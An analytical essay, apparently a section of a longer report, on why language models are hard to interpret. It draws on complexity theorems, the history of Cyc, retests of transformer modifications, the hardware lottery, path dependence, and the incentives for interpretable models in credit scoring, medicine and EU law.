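1a3orn also argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that language models are hard to interpret mainly because of their subject matter. Image networks build up detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. But people can write about anything that exists and much that doesn't, so a model trained on all human text has to represent far more. He predicts with high confidence that any model that matches a transformer's perplexity on text will also be hard to interpret at first. Perplexity measures how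 uncertain a model is about the next token, and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

This prediction is difficult to test, because the models that come close to transformers at predicting text are also large networks trained by gradient descent. 1a3orn expects models to become easier to understand with study. He imagines an astronomer in 1600 who calls the movements in Tycho Brahe's tables inscrutable, shortly before Kepler used those tables to discover his laws. But Kepler succeeded because a few short laws reproduce most of what the tables contain. No short law implies that tires are black or that Paris is in France, so a model has to store such facts more or less one by one.

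In a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks what Yudkowsky, who objects to inscrutable matrices, would prefer instead. If the source code of a more readable AI contained facts like "tires are usually black", Byrnes argues, engineers would have to write down an enormous number of facts and exceptions, and the code would become too complicated to understand. If it didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts for itself. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was too, and Yudkowsky still counts GPT-3 as inscrutable.

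The best-known attempt to write everything down is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his team had to enter: you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. His article *CYC* estimated that the work up to then had taken 100 person-years and produced about a million handwritten axioms. An essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives later totals of 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had expected Cyc to begin learning by itself from ordinary text once it knew enough, but Liu reports that this never happened.

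Byrnes is right that handwritten knowledge becomes unmanageable. Reading all of Cyc at one assertion every ten seconds during working hours would take about 40 years. But a person can still look up, read and correct any single assertion, which nobody can do with the entries of a weight matrix. Cyc was therefore not opaque in the way a transformer is, though it also wasn't capable enough to compete.

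The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a learning algorithm could discover that tires are black and record this in a format people know in advance, such as one entry per concept with links between related entries. There might be a billion entries, and nobody would have written them, but people would know how to find the one they needed.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a theorem in 2006 that might seem to rule this out. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

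*Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a universal predictor as one that eventually makes correct predictions for every pattern a computer can generate. Ray Solomonoff devised a method that does this in theory, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks how good a predictor that computers can run could be. A predictor learns a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes. If a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then its own complexity K(p) satisfies

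K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p. Ask it for the first symbol of a sequence, and write down the opposite.
2. Show p what has been written so far, ask for the next symbol, and write down the opposite again. Continue forever.
3. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence.
4. A program can generate the sequence by running p and reversing its answers. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than p.
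5. If p learns everything with a complexity of up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p must have a complexity of at least about n too.

The theorem implies less about language models than it seems to, because it concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to make them fail. A language model only has to predict text. Legg also shows that simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict a sequence that repeats a random string forever, however long the string is.

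He also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. By the 300th symbol, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore practically impossible to compute, and human text is unlikely to be one of them.

Legg's short predictor is useless in practice because it tries a huge number of programs before every prediction. With unlimited computation, a predictor can work everything out again each time instead of storing what it has learned. A language model has a fraction of a second per token and normally can't consult its training text, so it has to carry most of its knowledge in its weights. These practical limits are a better reason than Legg's theorem to expect capable models to be complex.

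### Bounds on explanations

More recent theorems deal with explanations directly. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, apart from small terms,

average log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning that a program could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. If the outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang infer that it can't be interpretable, because people can read and remember only so much. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

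For text, this bound is weak. An output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can always print the output directly. A 500-word answer is about 24,000 bits, so if a model's answers are about that long, the bound never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words. A complete explanation of a large language model would presumably have to be far longer, but this theorem doesn't imply that.

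*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) compares the complexity of an explanation with that of the model instead of that of the task. It shows that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, which is a formal version of Rudin's objection to separate explanations. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for a limited range of inputs.

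### Complex but organised

In a post he labels "intuitive speculation", Wyeth uses Legg's theorem to argue that someone could write a fairly short, readable algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Transformers seem to him to follow this pattern, because their learning algorithm is fairly simple but the trained model people use is highly complicated. He adds that a maximally compressed object always looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression.

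The weak step is from "complex" to "impossible to understand". A zipped encyclopedia looks like noise, yet it has nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity as the original, because a short program converts either one into the other. A reader can look up tires in the original but not in the raw zip file. Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't distinguish a readable format from an unreadable one.

Rao's definition has the same problem, because it counts a function as interpretable whenever its complexity is below some threshold. That would exclude the encyclopedia and include some very puzzling programs. For example, one program starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The rule fits on one line, but nobody has proved that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

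Legg's own proofs include a complex predictor that people can understand. To show that a complexity only slightly above n is enough, he describes a predictor that runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, so the predictor must also be given the number that never do. That number is about n bits long and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity, while the procedure can be explained in a paragraph.

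These theorems limit how simple a capable model can be as a whole, which rules out a language model that a person could work through from start to finish. They do not limit how well the model's knowledge could be divided into parts, or whether people could know the format of each part. Trained networks are not maximally compressed anyway, since the order of their hidden units takes up space in the weight file but does not affect the output.

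The comparison with an encyclopedia may still understate how hard a model is to understand. An article about tires can be separate from one about Paris, but a writer's sense of which word sounds right draws on a great deal of reading at once. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It) grants that a language model might produce the same behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, in which case there might be no short and complete description of it. It still argues, correctly, that the existence of ChatGPT doesn't show that intelligence has to be messy, but ChatGPT's existence isn't evidence that a tidy version is possible either.

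### What a better format might cost

Some formats are easier to question than others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares them by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval. With a decision tree, a computer can check every endpoint marked "approve" and count how many of the applicant's details would have to change to reach it. With a multilayer network that takes 30 yes-or-no inputs, it may have to search a large share of about a billion combinations. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, such questions are harder to answer for multilayer networks than for a type of decision diagram that includes trees. Linear models also come out as easier than multilayer networks.

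A model made of readable parts can still be hard to understand. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that explanations for a group of decision trees become manageable only when the group is small. If an algorithm has to consider every combination of one endpoint from each tree, two trees with 100 endpoints each have 10,000 combinations, and ten such trees have 10^20.

Knowledge that is stored in an easily queried form may take up more space. Knowledge compilation does the hard computation once, in advance, by converting logical statements into forms that computers can query quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* compares these forms by how compactly they store the same content and which queries they can answer quickly. According to *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026), the field studies how to trade compactness for quick answers. Superposition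 does the reverse, storing knowledge compactly but making it harder to query. If the same trade-off applies to language models, a well-organised one could be much larger than a transformer with the same knowledge. But these results are about exact logical statements, and nobody has measured the size difference for the less exact knowledge in language models.

### Readable goals and restricted construction

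People who worry about dangerous AI may not need to read everything an AI system knows, as long as they can read its goal. A designer might therefore allow an opaque model of the world but keep the goal separate and readable. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a superhuman system that people fully understand. Programmers wrote it by hand, and anyone with the code can see what each part does.

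Chess suits this approach because the rules define winning exactly. A goal like "keep people safe" has to refer to the system's own concept of a person, which would be in the opaque part. A system with a readable goal and a distorted concept could still do something its designers didn't intend. Knowing the training objective isn't enough either. Wyeth points out that developers know exactly which loss a transformer minimises in pretraining, but the trained model may pursue something else.

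Another approach is to restrict how a system is built, as developers of secure software do. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. But every program must stop if its language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions and no other way to repeat a step. This is true even of a million-line program that nobody has read, so complexity alone doesn't prevent proof. Similarly, Steerling is built so that each token's score divides exactly into three parts, whatever the model has learned.

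Each guarantee covers only the property that its restriction was designed to ensure, and nobody knows of a restriction that would prevent a model from deceiving people. Legg also proves that any given system of mathematics has a complexity limit, and that nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a level of complexity above that limit. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits, which is tiny compared with a language model. But his result rules out only proofs of how powerful a predictor is, so it could still be possible to prove, for instance, that the predictor always stops.

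### Labels guarantee nothing

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the supposedly readable alternatives to neural networks aren't readable either. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and so make it slippery. The diagram looks clear only because of its labels. The mathematics would be identical if the labels were random strings, or if the variables stood for exercise, room temperature and sleep. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world, and a label doesn't establish that connection. He thinks it is no easier to check that a node labelled "tree" represents trees than to check that a neuron does.

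Leakage in concept bottlenecks supports Wentworth's warning. He even suggests that deep learning's success may be fortunate, since unlabelled units at least don't give people a false sense of understanding.

But even without its labels, the diagram would show that the first variable affects the last only through the variable for wetness. A reader would have only five variables to identify and few connections to test. Gao and colleagues relied on the same advantage when they traced circuits in their unlabelled sparse transformers.

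Byrnes makes a related objection in a review of Wentworth's post. He agrees with the main point but finds the title too strong, because a logical or probabilistic model might need far fewer parts than a neural network for the same task. If that model needs five unlabelled parameters and the network needs 5,000, it is easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. Byrnes expects models with general intelligence to be in the second situation whichever method people use.

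A model's total number of parts matters less when people want to check one decision at a time and each decision uses only a few of those parts. Steerling uses only a small fraction of its concepts at each position in the text, whereas a dense transformer uses nearly all of its weights to predict each token.

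## Does the field adopt better architectures when they appear?

Labs do adopt better architectures, but nearly all the changes they have adopted since 2017 replace one part of the transformer and save compute or lower the loss. They have little reason to switch to a design that only matches the current one. Labs can take years to adopt even a better design if it runs poorly on existing chips or few people know how to train it.

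### Five changes that spread

Today's open language models differ from the original 2017 transformer in several ways. The dates of wide use in this table are approximate.

| Change | What it does | Published | Wide use in leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated activations | Multiply each hidden unit's output by a second learned signal | 2017; the versions now in use, 2020 | By 2023 |
| Rotary position encoding | Rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares, by an angle that depends on each token's position | 2021 | By 2023 |
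| Grouped-query attention | Lets several attention heads share what the model stores about earlier tokens | 2023 | By 2024 |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to a few of many feed-forward modules | 2017 for language models | From about 2024 |
| Hybrids of attention with state-space or linear layers | Replace most attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size | 2022 | Some models since 2025, such as Qwen3-Next; not yet standard |

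*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with the first three changes as the community standard, shared by Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 2, Qwen and Mistral. In the paper's test model, 32 attention heads share eight sets of stored numbers, so the model needs a quarter of the memory for earlier tokens that it would need if every head kept its own set. Laboratories use this sharing, called grouped-query attention, to save memory rather than to improve accuracy. So they will rebuild part of a model for a benefit other than accuracy, at least when it reduces their costs.

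Mixtures of experts took longest to spread, although the evidence for them was good early on. In a 2021 comparison, a mixture-of-experts model reached a loss of 1.758, against 1.838 for a standard (dense) transformer that did nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token. Most leading open models stayed dense for about three more years. The mixture-of-experts model in that comparison had five times as many parameters as the dense one, all of which take up memory, and it needed more complicated software.

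Gao and colleagues include gated activations and mixtures of experts in their survey of interpretable language models. But laboratories adopted both for efficiency, and models with both are still opaque.

### Most published improvements fail a retest

The 2021 comparison comes from Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, who wanted to know why so few of the many proposed changes had caught on. They rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase and tested them like this:

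1. Start from a transformer with 223 million parameters. Make one change, keeping either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic about the same where possible.
2. Train every variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text with the same settings, such as the learning rate. Repeat the first eighth of training five times to see how much the loss varies by chance.
3. Train the result further on language understanding, summarising and question answering, and measure its scores. Separately, train each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

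Most variants did no better than the original. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, or inventions from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. These are some of the results:

| Variant | Parameters | Training steps per second | Final loss | Language understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 |
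| SwiGLU, a gated activation | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| Bilinear layers | 223 million | 3.59 | 1.798 | 75.3 |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts | 1.1 billion | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 million | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 |

The bilinear layers are the kind whose behaviour Pearce and colleagues later read directly from the weights. They clearly beat the standard layer of the time and trained slightly faster. SwiGLU's final loss was another 0.5% lower, and at the end of the short repeated runs its lead was several times larger than the variation between runs. At the scaling exponent used earlier, the 0.5% difference is equivalent to roughly 9% more compute. Laboratories chose SwiGLU, so a fairly small advantage was apparently enough. A more readable component can therefore nearly match the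 best one and still go unused. This does not show that laboratories weighed readability and rejected it, because the work on reading bilinear layers appeared three years later.

Narang and colleagues used the same settings for every variant, which could have put the unfamiliar ones at a disadvantage. They argue that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on delicate tuning, and they also tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, but the better one cut early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing more than half of the gap to the original transformer's 2.182. Shared settings can make a new design look considerably worse than it is, and most interpretable designs have had far less tuning than the transformer.

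Narang and colleagues also argue that if the changes worked reliably in other people's code, more people would probably have adopted them. They use this argument only to support a conclusion they had tested directly. Nobody has run a comparable test of interpretable architectures.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes, using models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens. They scored each model on 12 tests. They trained the baseline three times, and its average score of 48.3% typically varied by about 0.2 points between runs. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%, so they applied a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed, and one of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

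The verdict may be a little harsh. Seven of the other changes that beat the baseline at the smaller size also completed training at the larger size, and all seven still beat the baseline there, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But all seven were compared with the same single run of the larger baseline, so if that run scored unusually low, all seven gains would be exaggerated.

### What this means for claims of parity

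Researchers who propose interpretable architectures usually test them at one small size, in their own code, and often with a single training run. HybridNorm would have passed that kind of test. A small rise in loss can also accompany a large drop in test scores. When Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the attention formula with a sigmoid, a simpler function, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but the average test score fell by 16 points. Another change to attention raised the loss more, by 3.0%, but lowered the score less, by 6 points.

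Zhao and colleagues found such large drops alongside small loss gaps only where they had altered the output of attention. Kerce and Fox's Dual-Stream Transformer also alters that output, by restricting how attention heads mix what they copy. Its 2.5% increase in loss might therefore come with a larger drop in ability, and finding out would require testing it on actual tasks.

The retests are more encouraging for interpretable designs, which only need to match the baseline to succeed. Most inventors claim that their change improves the model, so for them a tie counts as a failure. Seven of the 19 changes that Zhao and colleagues tested at 1.2 billion parameters were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, so small departures from the standard design often match it.

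### Convolutional networks caught up but did not return

Image recognition offers a more direct test of whether equal performance leads to adoption. Convolutional networks dominated the field for almost a decade. In 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* introduced the vision transformer and reported that it needed two to four times less compute than a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, to reach the same performance. Researchers increasingly switched to vision transformers.

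The ResNet was several years old by then, so the comparison favoured the newer architecture. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes an updated convolutional network, ConvNeXt, that performed as well as or better than vision transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues tested the claim that convolutional networks fall behind when trained with much more data and compute. They trained a family of networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and compared them with published results for transformers. The compute figures are their estimates, in hours on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google AI chip.

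| Model | Type | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Pretraining compute (core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Smith and colleagues find no strong evidence that pretrained vision transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. If so, much of the field switched to transformers based on comparisons with outdated convolutional networks. Even after this finding, convolutional networks do not seem to have become the usual choice for large models again.

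Transformers had also improved, so inertia is only part of the explanation. Three months before Smith and colleagues published, *Patch n' Pack* (2023) presented a vision transformer that, in its tests, matched the best earlier one with a quarter of the compute, mainly by packing images of different sizes together so that the model could process more of them. Smith and colleagues did not compare their networks with it. They point out that transformers can use similar components for images and other kinds of data, which matters to a laboratory that wants one model for both images and text.

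An interpretable architecture would face the same difficulty. By the time its developers had matched a published transformer, others would probably have improved the transformer, and engineers would still find it convenient to use one design for everything.

Even the tie between the two kinds of image network depends on the chip. NFNets, which are convolutional, suit the TPU-v4, where the largest one takes slightly less compute to train than the transformer ViT-g/14. On the older TPU-v3, Smith and colleagues estimate that this NFNet would need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints "250", evidently meaning thousands), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.

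### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, when researchers first trained deep convolutional networks with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affects the loss. But ordinary processors handled one instruction at a time and were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The dominant programming languages of AI research, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic. Deep networks became practical only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games and film animation. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year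 later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Someone in 1995 who took lack of adoption as evidence against an architecture would have dismissed deep networks as unworkable. People couldn't build workable ones with the computers they had, but the idea was sound.

Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse, because chips increasingly specialise in the operations that current networks use. She cites capsule networks, a 2017 image architecture designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so manufacturers build for architectures that are already in demand. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to generative AI, where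 chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which Steerling uses.

Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing software and algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for those chips. Hooker thought it reasonable to expect the next few generations of chips or software to handle scattered zeros better. Five years later, they still did not handle them well enough for weight-sparse transformers.

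The hardware lottery can explain the absence of only some interpretable designs. It is a good explanation for weight-sparse transformers but a poor one for bilinear layers and Steerling's concept layer, which consist largely of dense matrix multiplications and run well on ordinary AI chips. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a particular failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so people can use the lottery to excuse almost any failure.

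### How an early lead can become permanent

Economists have a more general account of how a worse technology might win. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, because users gain experience and engineers fix the faults. In its model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each takes whichever offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it.

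*Path dependence*, an encyclopedia article by Puffert, reproduces a numerical example from Arthur's later work. Buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. A buyer's favourite is worth 10 at first and the other is worth 8, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. While neither is far ahead, buyers follow their own taste, and the lead rises and falls at random. But once A, say, is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its added value outweighs the two-point difference in taste, and from then on even buyers who prefer B choose A. One technology takes over after about 440 adoptions on average, and chance decides which.

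Here neither technology is better for everyone. In a variation, all buyers are alike, but B has more room to improve:

payoff of A = 10 + 0.1 × (number who have adopted A)

payoff of B = 4 + 0.3 × (number who have adopted B)

The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. This raises A to 10.1 and leaves B at 4, so every later buyer takes A too. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would be worth 31 if those buyers had chosen it instead. B would have overtaken A after 30 adoptions, and by the 61st buyer its later gains would have made up for the early losses. But no buyer has a reason to bear those losses for the benefit of the others. According to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the tendency can become even stronger when buyers consider what they expect later buyers to choose.

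An interpretable architecture could be in B's position. Transformers have had years of work on training recipes, software and chips, while Guide Labs lost part of Steerling's performance to a poor schedule for hiding tokens, the kind of mistake people learn to avoid with experience. The model shows that this is possible, but not that any interpretable architecture has B's steeper curve. An architecture that was simply worse would also have no users.

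### Do such cases occur in practice?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that buyers and sellers can look ahead. As Puffert summarises their argument, a company that owned B could sell it below cost until it had enough users, then raise the price. An inferior technology would survive only where the cost of switching exceeded the benefit, and keeping the inferior technology would then be sensible.

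Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known historical examples of an inferior technology winning. The economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard won because typing schools happened to teach it first, and then kept out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind the strongest claims for Dvorak were dubious. Studies they cite put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most, although the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Neither figure would clearly justify retraining everyone. The Betamax video system, which lost to VHS, may not have been better for most customers, because its early cassettes were too short to record an American football game.

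Puffert, who defends the theory, has a stronger example in Britain's small coal wagons. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the law protected the owners' rights, and a railway would have saved little until most wagons were larger. The small wagons remained in use until the government nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War.

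Unlike those railways, an AI laboratory can change its architecture without waiting for its competitors, and its customers may not notice. It also trains new models from scratch fairly often, so an old choice does not bind it for decades. The five changes in the first table spread under these conditions. The experience that has accumulated around transformers could still hold back an interpretable design.

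A wealthy laboratory could pay for the missing experience, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, but only if it believed the design would eventually win and stood to benefit enough when it did. The benefit is doubtful because competitors can copy a published architecture. Arthur's model assumes this situation, in which nobody owns or promotes either technology.

### How much work has gone into interpretable designs?

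No reliable total exists for either kind of research, but the largest training runs give a rough idea. Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10^22 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token, that is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 500 times as many. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, most other interpretable designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

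Author counts are a cruder measure of research effort. OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers has six authors, while the report on PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, has 67. Building a large model takes many people who do no architecture research, so the difference in research effort is probably smaller than the difference in author counts.

The range of interpretable designs is also limited. Gao and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to late 2025, describes about twenty for language models, and several of those are mixtures of experts built mainly for efficiency. By comparison, Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues together retested about 60 of the changes proposed to the standard transformer. According to the survey, explaining models after training has long been the default approach, so much of the effort to understand language models has gone into analyzing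 standard networks rather than building interpretable ones.

A small budget doesn't excuse every failure. Narang and colleagues detected the advantage of gated activations in models with 223 million parameters, so a readable design that clearly performs better should show it in fairly inexpensive experiments. Showing that a design keeps up with the transformer as both grow is much more expensive, because it requires training matched pairs of models at several sizes and tuning both models in each pair.

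## Who gains from an interpretable model, and who pays for it?

Developers benefit from understanding their models, but rarely enough to accept lower performance or much extra work. People wrongly judged by a model would often benefit more, but they don't choose which model is used. Laws on credit and high-risk AI require explanations, but companies can often provide them without switching to an interpretable model. When OpenAI wanted to understand its models better after a series of safety incidents in 2026, it turned to firms that examine standard networks.

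### Profiting from an opaque model

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin argues that companies profit from opaque models while other people are harmed by the mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because someone mistyped an entry in a complicated risk score, but the company that sells the score is unaffected. Such mistakes are likely when a score has many inputs. If each of COMPAS's 130 factors has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. With the same error rate, only 3% of forms will contain one for a rule list that needs just age, sex and prior offences.

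The short model is also hard to sell. Rudin prints another model for predicting arrest after release from prison, which has five items. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24, loses one for being 40 or older, and can get a point for each of two other items. The total gives the risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which corresponds to a 73% risk. Anyone who has seen the list can use it for free, so a company could hardly charge for each prediction.

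This is a reason to keep a model secret, not to make it complicated. FICO builds its credit scores from scorecards, which are readable models, but it keeps the exact points secret and sells the scores at a profit. Rudin's argument is weaker still for language models. Their developers mostly sell answers, and a competitor who learned that a model had a concept layer would still have to pay for a large training run. Laboratories do guard their designs, though. When Anthropic agreed to give employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, it excluded model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

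Rudin's other explanation is that interpretable models take more labour. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what "interpretable" means for the task and create meaningful columns in the data, and finding a good model is often harder than ordinary training. Many organisations have no analysts who can do this. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. Even if that is true for society, it may not persuade the company. Suppose an interpretable model takes $200,000 of extra work and prevents $1 million of harm, of which the company would have paid $50,000. Society would gain $800,000, but the company would lose $150,000.

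Rudin therefore proposes a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, her statement to the US Senate, applies this rule to bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That version might be more useful for settling whether interpretable models match opaque ones, because companies would have to run and publish the comparisons that are now missing. Rudin accepts that the stronger rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

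### Reasons for refusing a loan

Credit is a market where the law already makes some interpretability valuable. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons, at least on request. A scorecard makes this easy. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
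|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 30 | 5 |

In this invented example, the main reasons are payment history and heavy use of existing credit. Official commentary on the regulation permits this method and others. Scorecards have survived partly because they produce reasons this way and because lenders' staff and regulators know how to check them.

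Some neural networks can also meet the requirement. Equifax, a credit bureau, sells one called NeuroDecision, in which a change in any one factor can move the score in only one direction. For example, in a small network with one hidden layer, if higher inputs are always better and no weight is negative, raising an input can never lower the score. The lender can then reset one factor at a time to its best value and see how far the score rises. If clearing the missed payments would add 35 points and paying down debt would add 20, the lender can give those as the reasons, in that order. Without the restriction, the same test might imply that an applicant should have missed more payments. The hidden units still have no labelled meaning, so the network is interpretable only in the way the lender needs.

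Other lenders use boosted trees and get their reasons from post-hoc tools. Regulators haven't prohibited this. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from giving accurate reasons, and that lenders who used post-hoc explanations had to be able to check them. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the law itself.

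Evidence from the credit market is mixed on whether developers are rewarded for interpretability. Lenders still use readable and constrained models where the law gives these models a practical advantage and where they lose little accuracy. But the legal advantage comes only from producing reasons for credit decisions. If a post-hoc tool can produce acceptable reasons, a lender has little incentive to give up even a small gain in accuracy.

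### A seizure score

In medicine, the demand for an interpretable model may come from the doctors who use it. Rudin's laboratory and a group of neurologists developed 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists look for certain patterns in a recording of the patient's brain activity, give points for each, and convert the total into a risk of seizure. Rudin says that the model is as accurate as any opaque model anyone could build from the same data, and that doctors could use it for these patients only because they can understand it. She helped develop it, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

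A lender mostly needs to justify a refusal after making it, while a neurologist needs to know what a score leaves out before she acts on it, because she may have seen something that isn't in the data. She can add that in her head to a short list of points, but she can't tell whether an opaque score already counts it. She is also responsible for the patient, so the person choosing the model gets more of the benefit of avoiding a mistake than in lending.

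Rudin sees a trend towards accepting opaque models in medicine, particularly for images, where interpretable models are harder to build. She cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays. The word describes the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs, so the network could be much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based only on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Rudin objected that the regulation required an explanation rather than an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete.

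In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company can often work this out by running an opaque model again with different inputs. Rudin thinks such explanations are usually inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from one person to the next.

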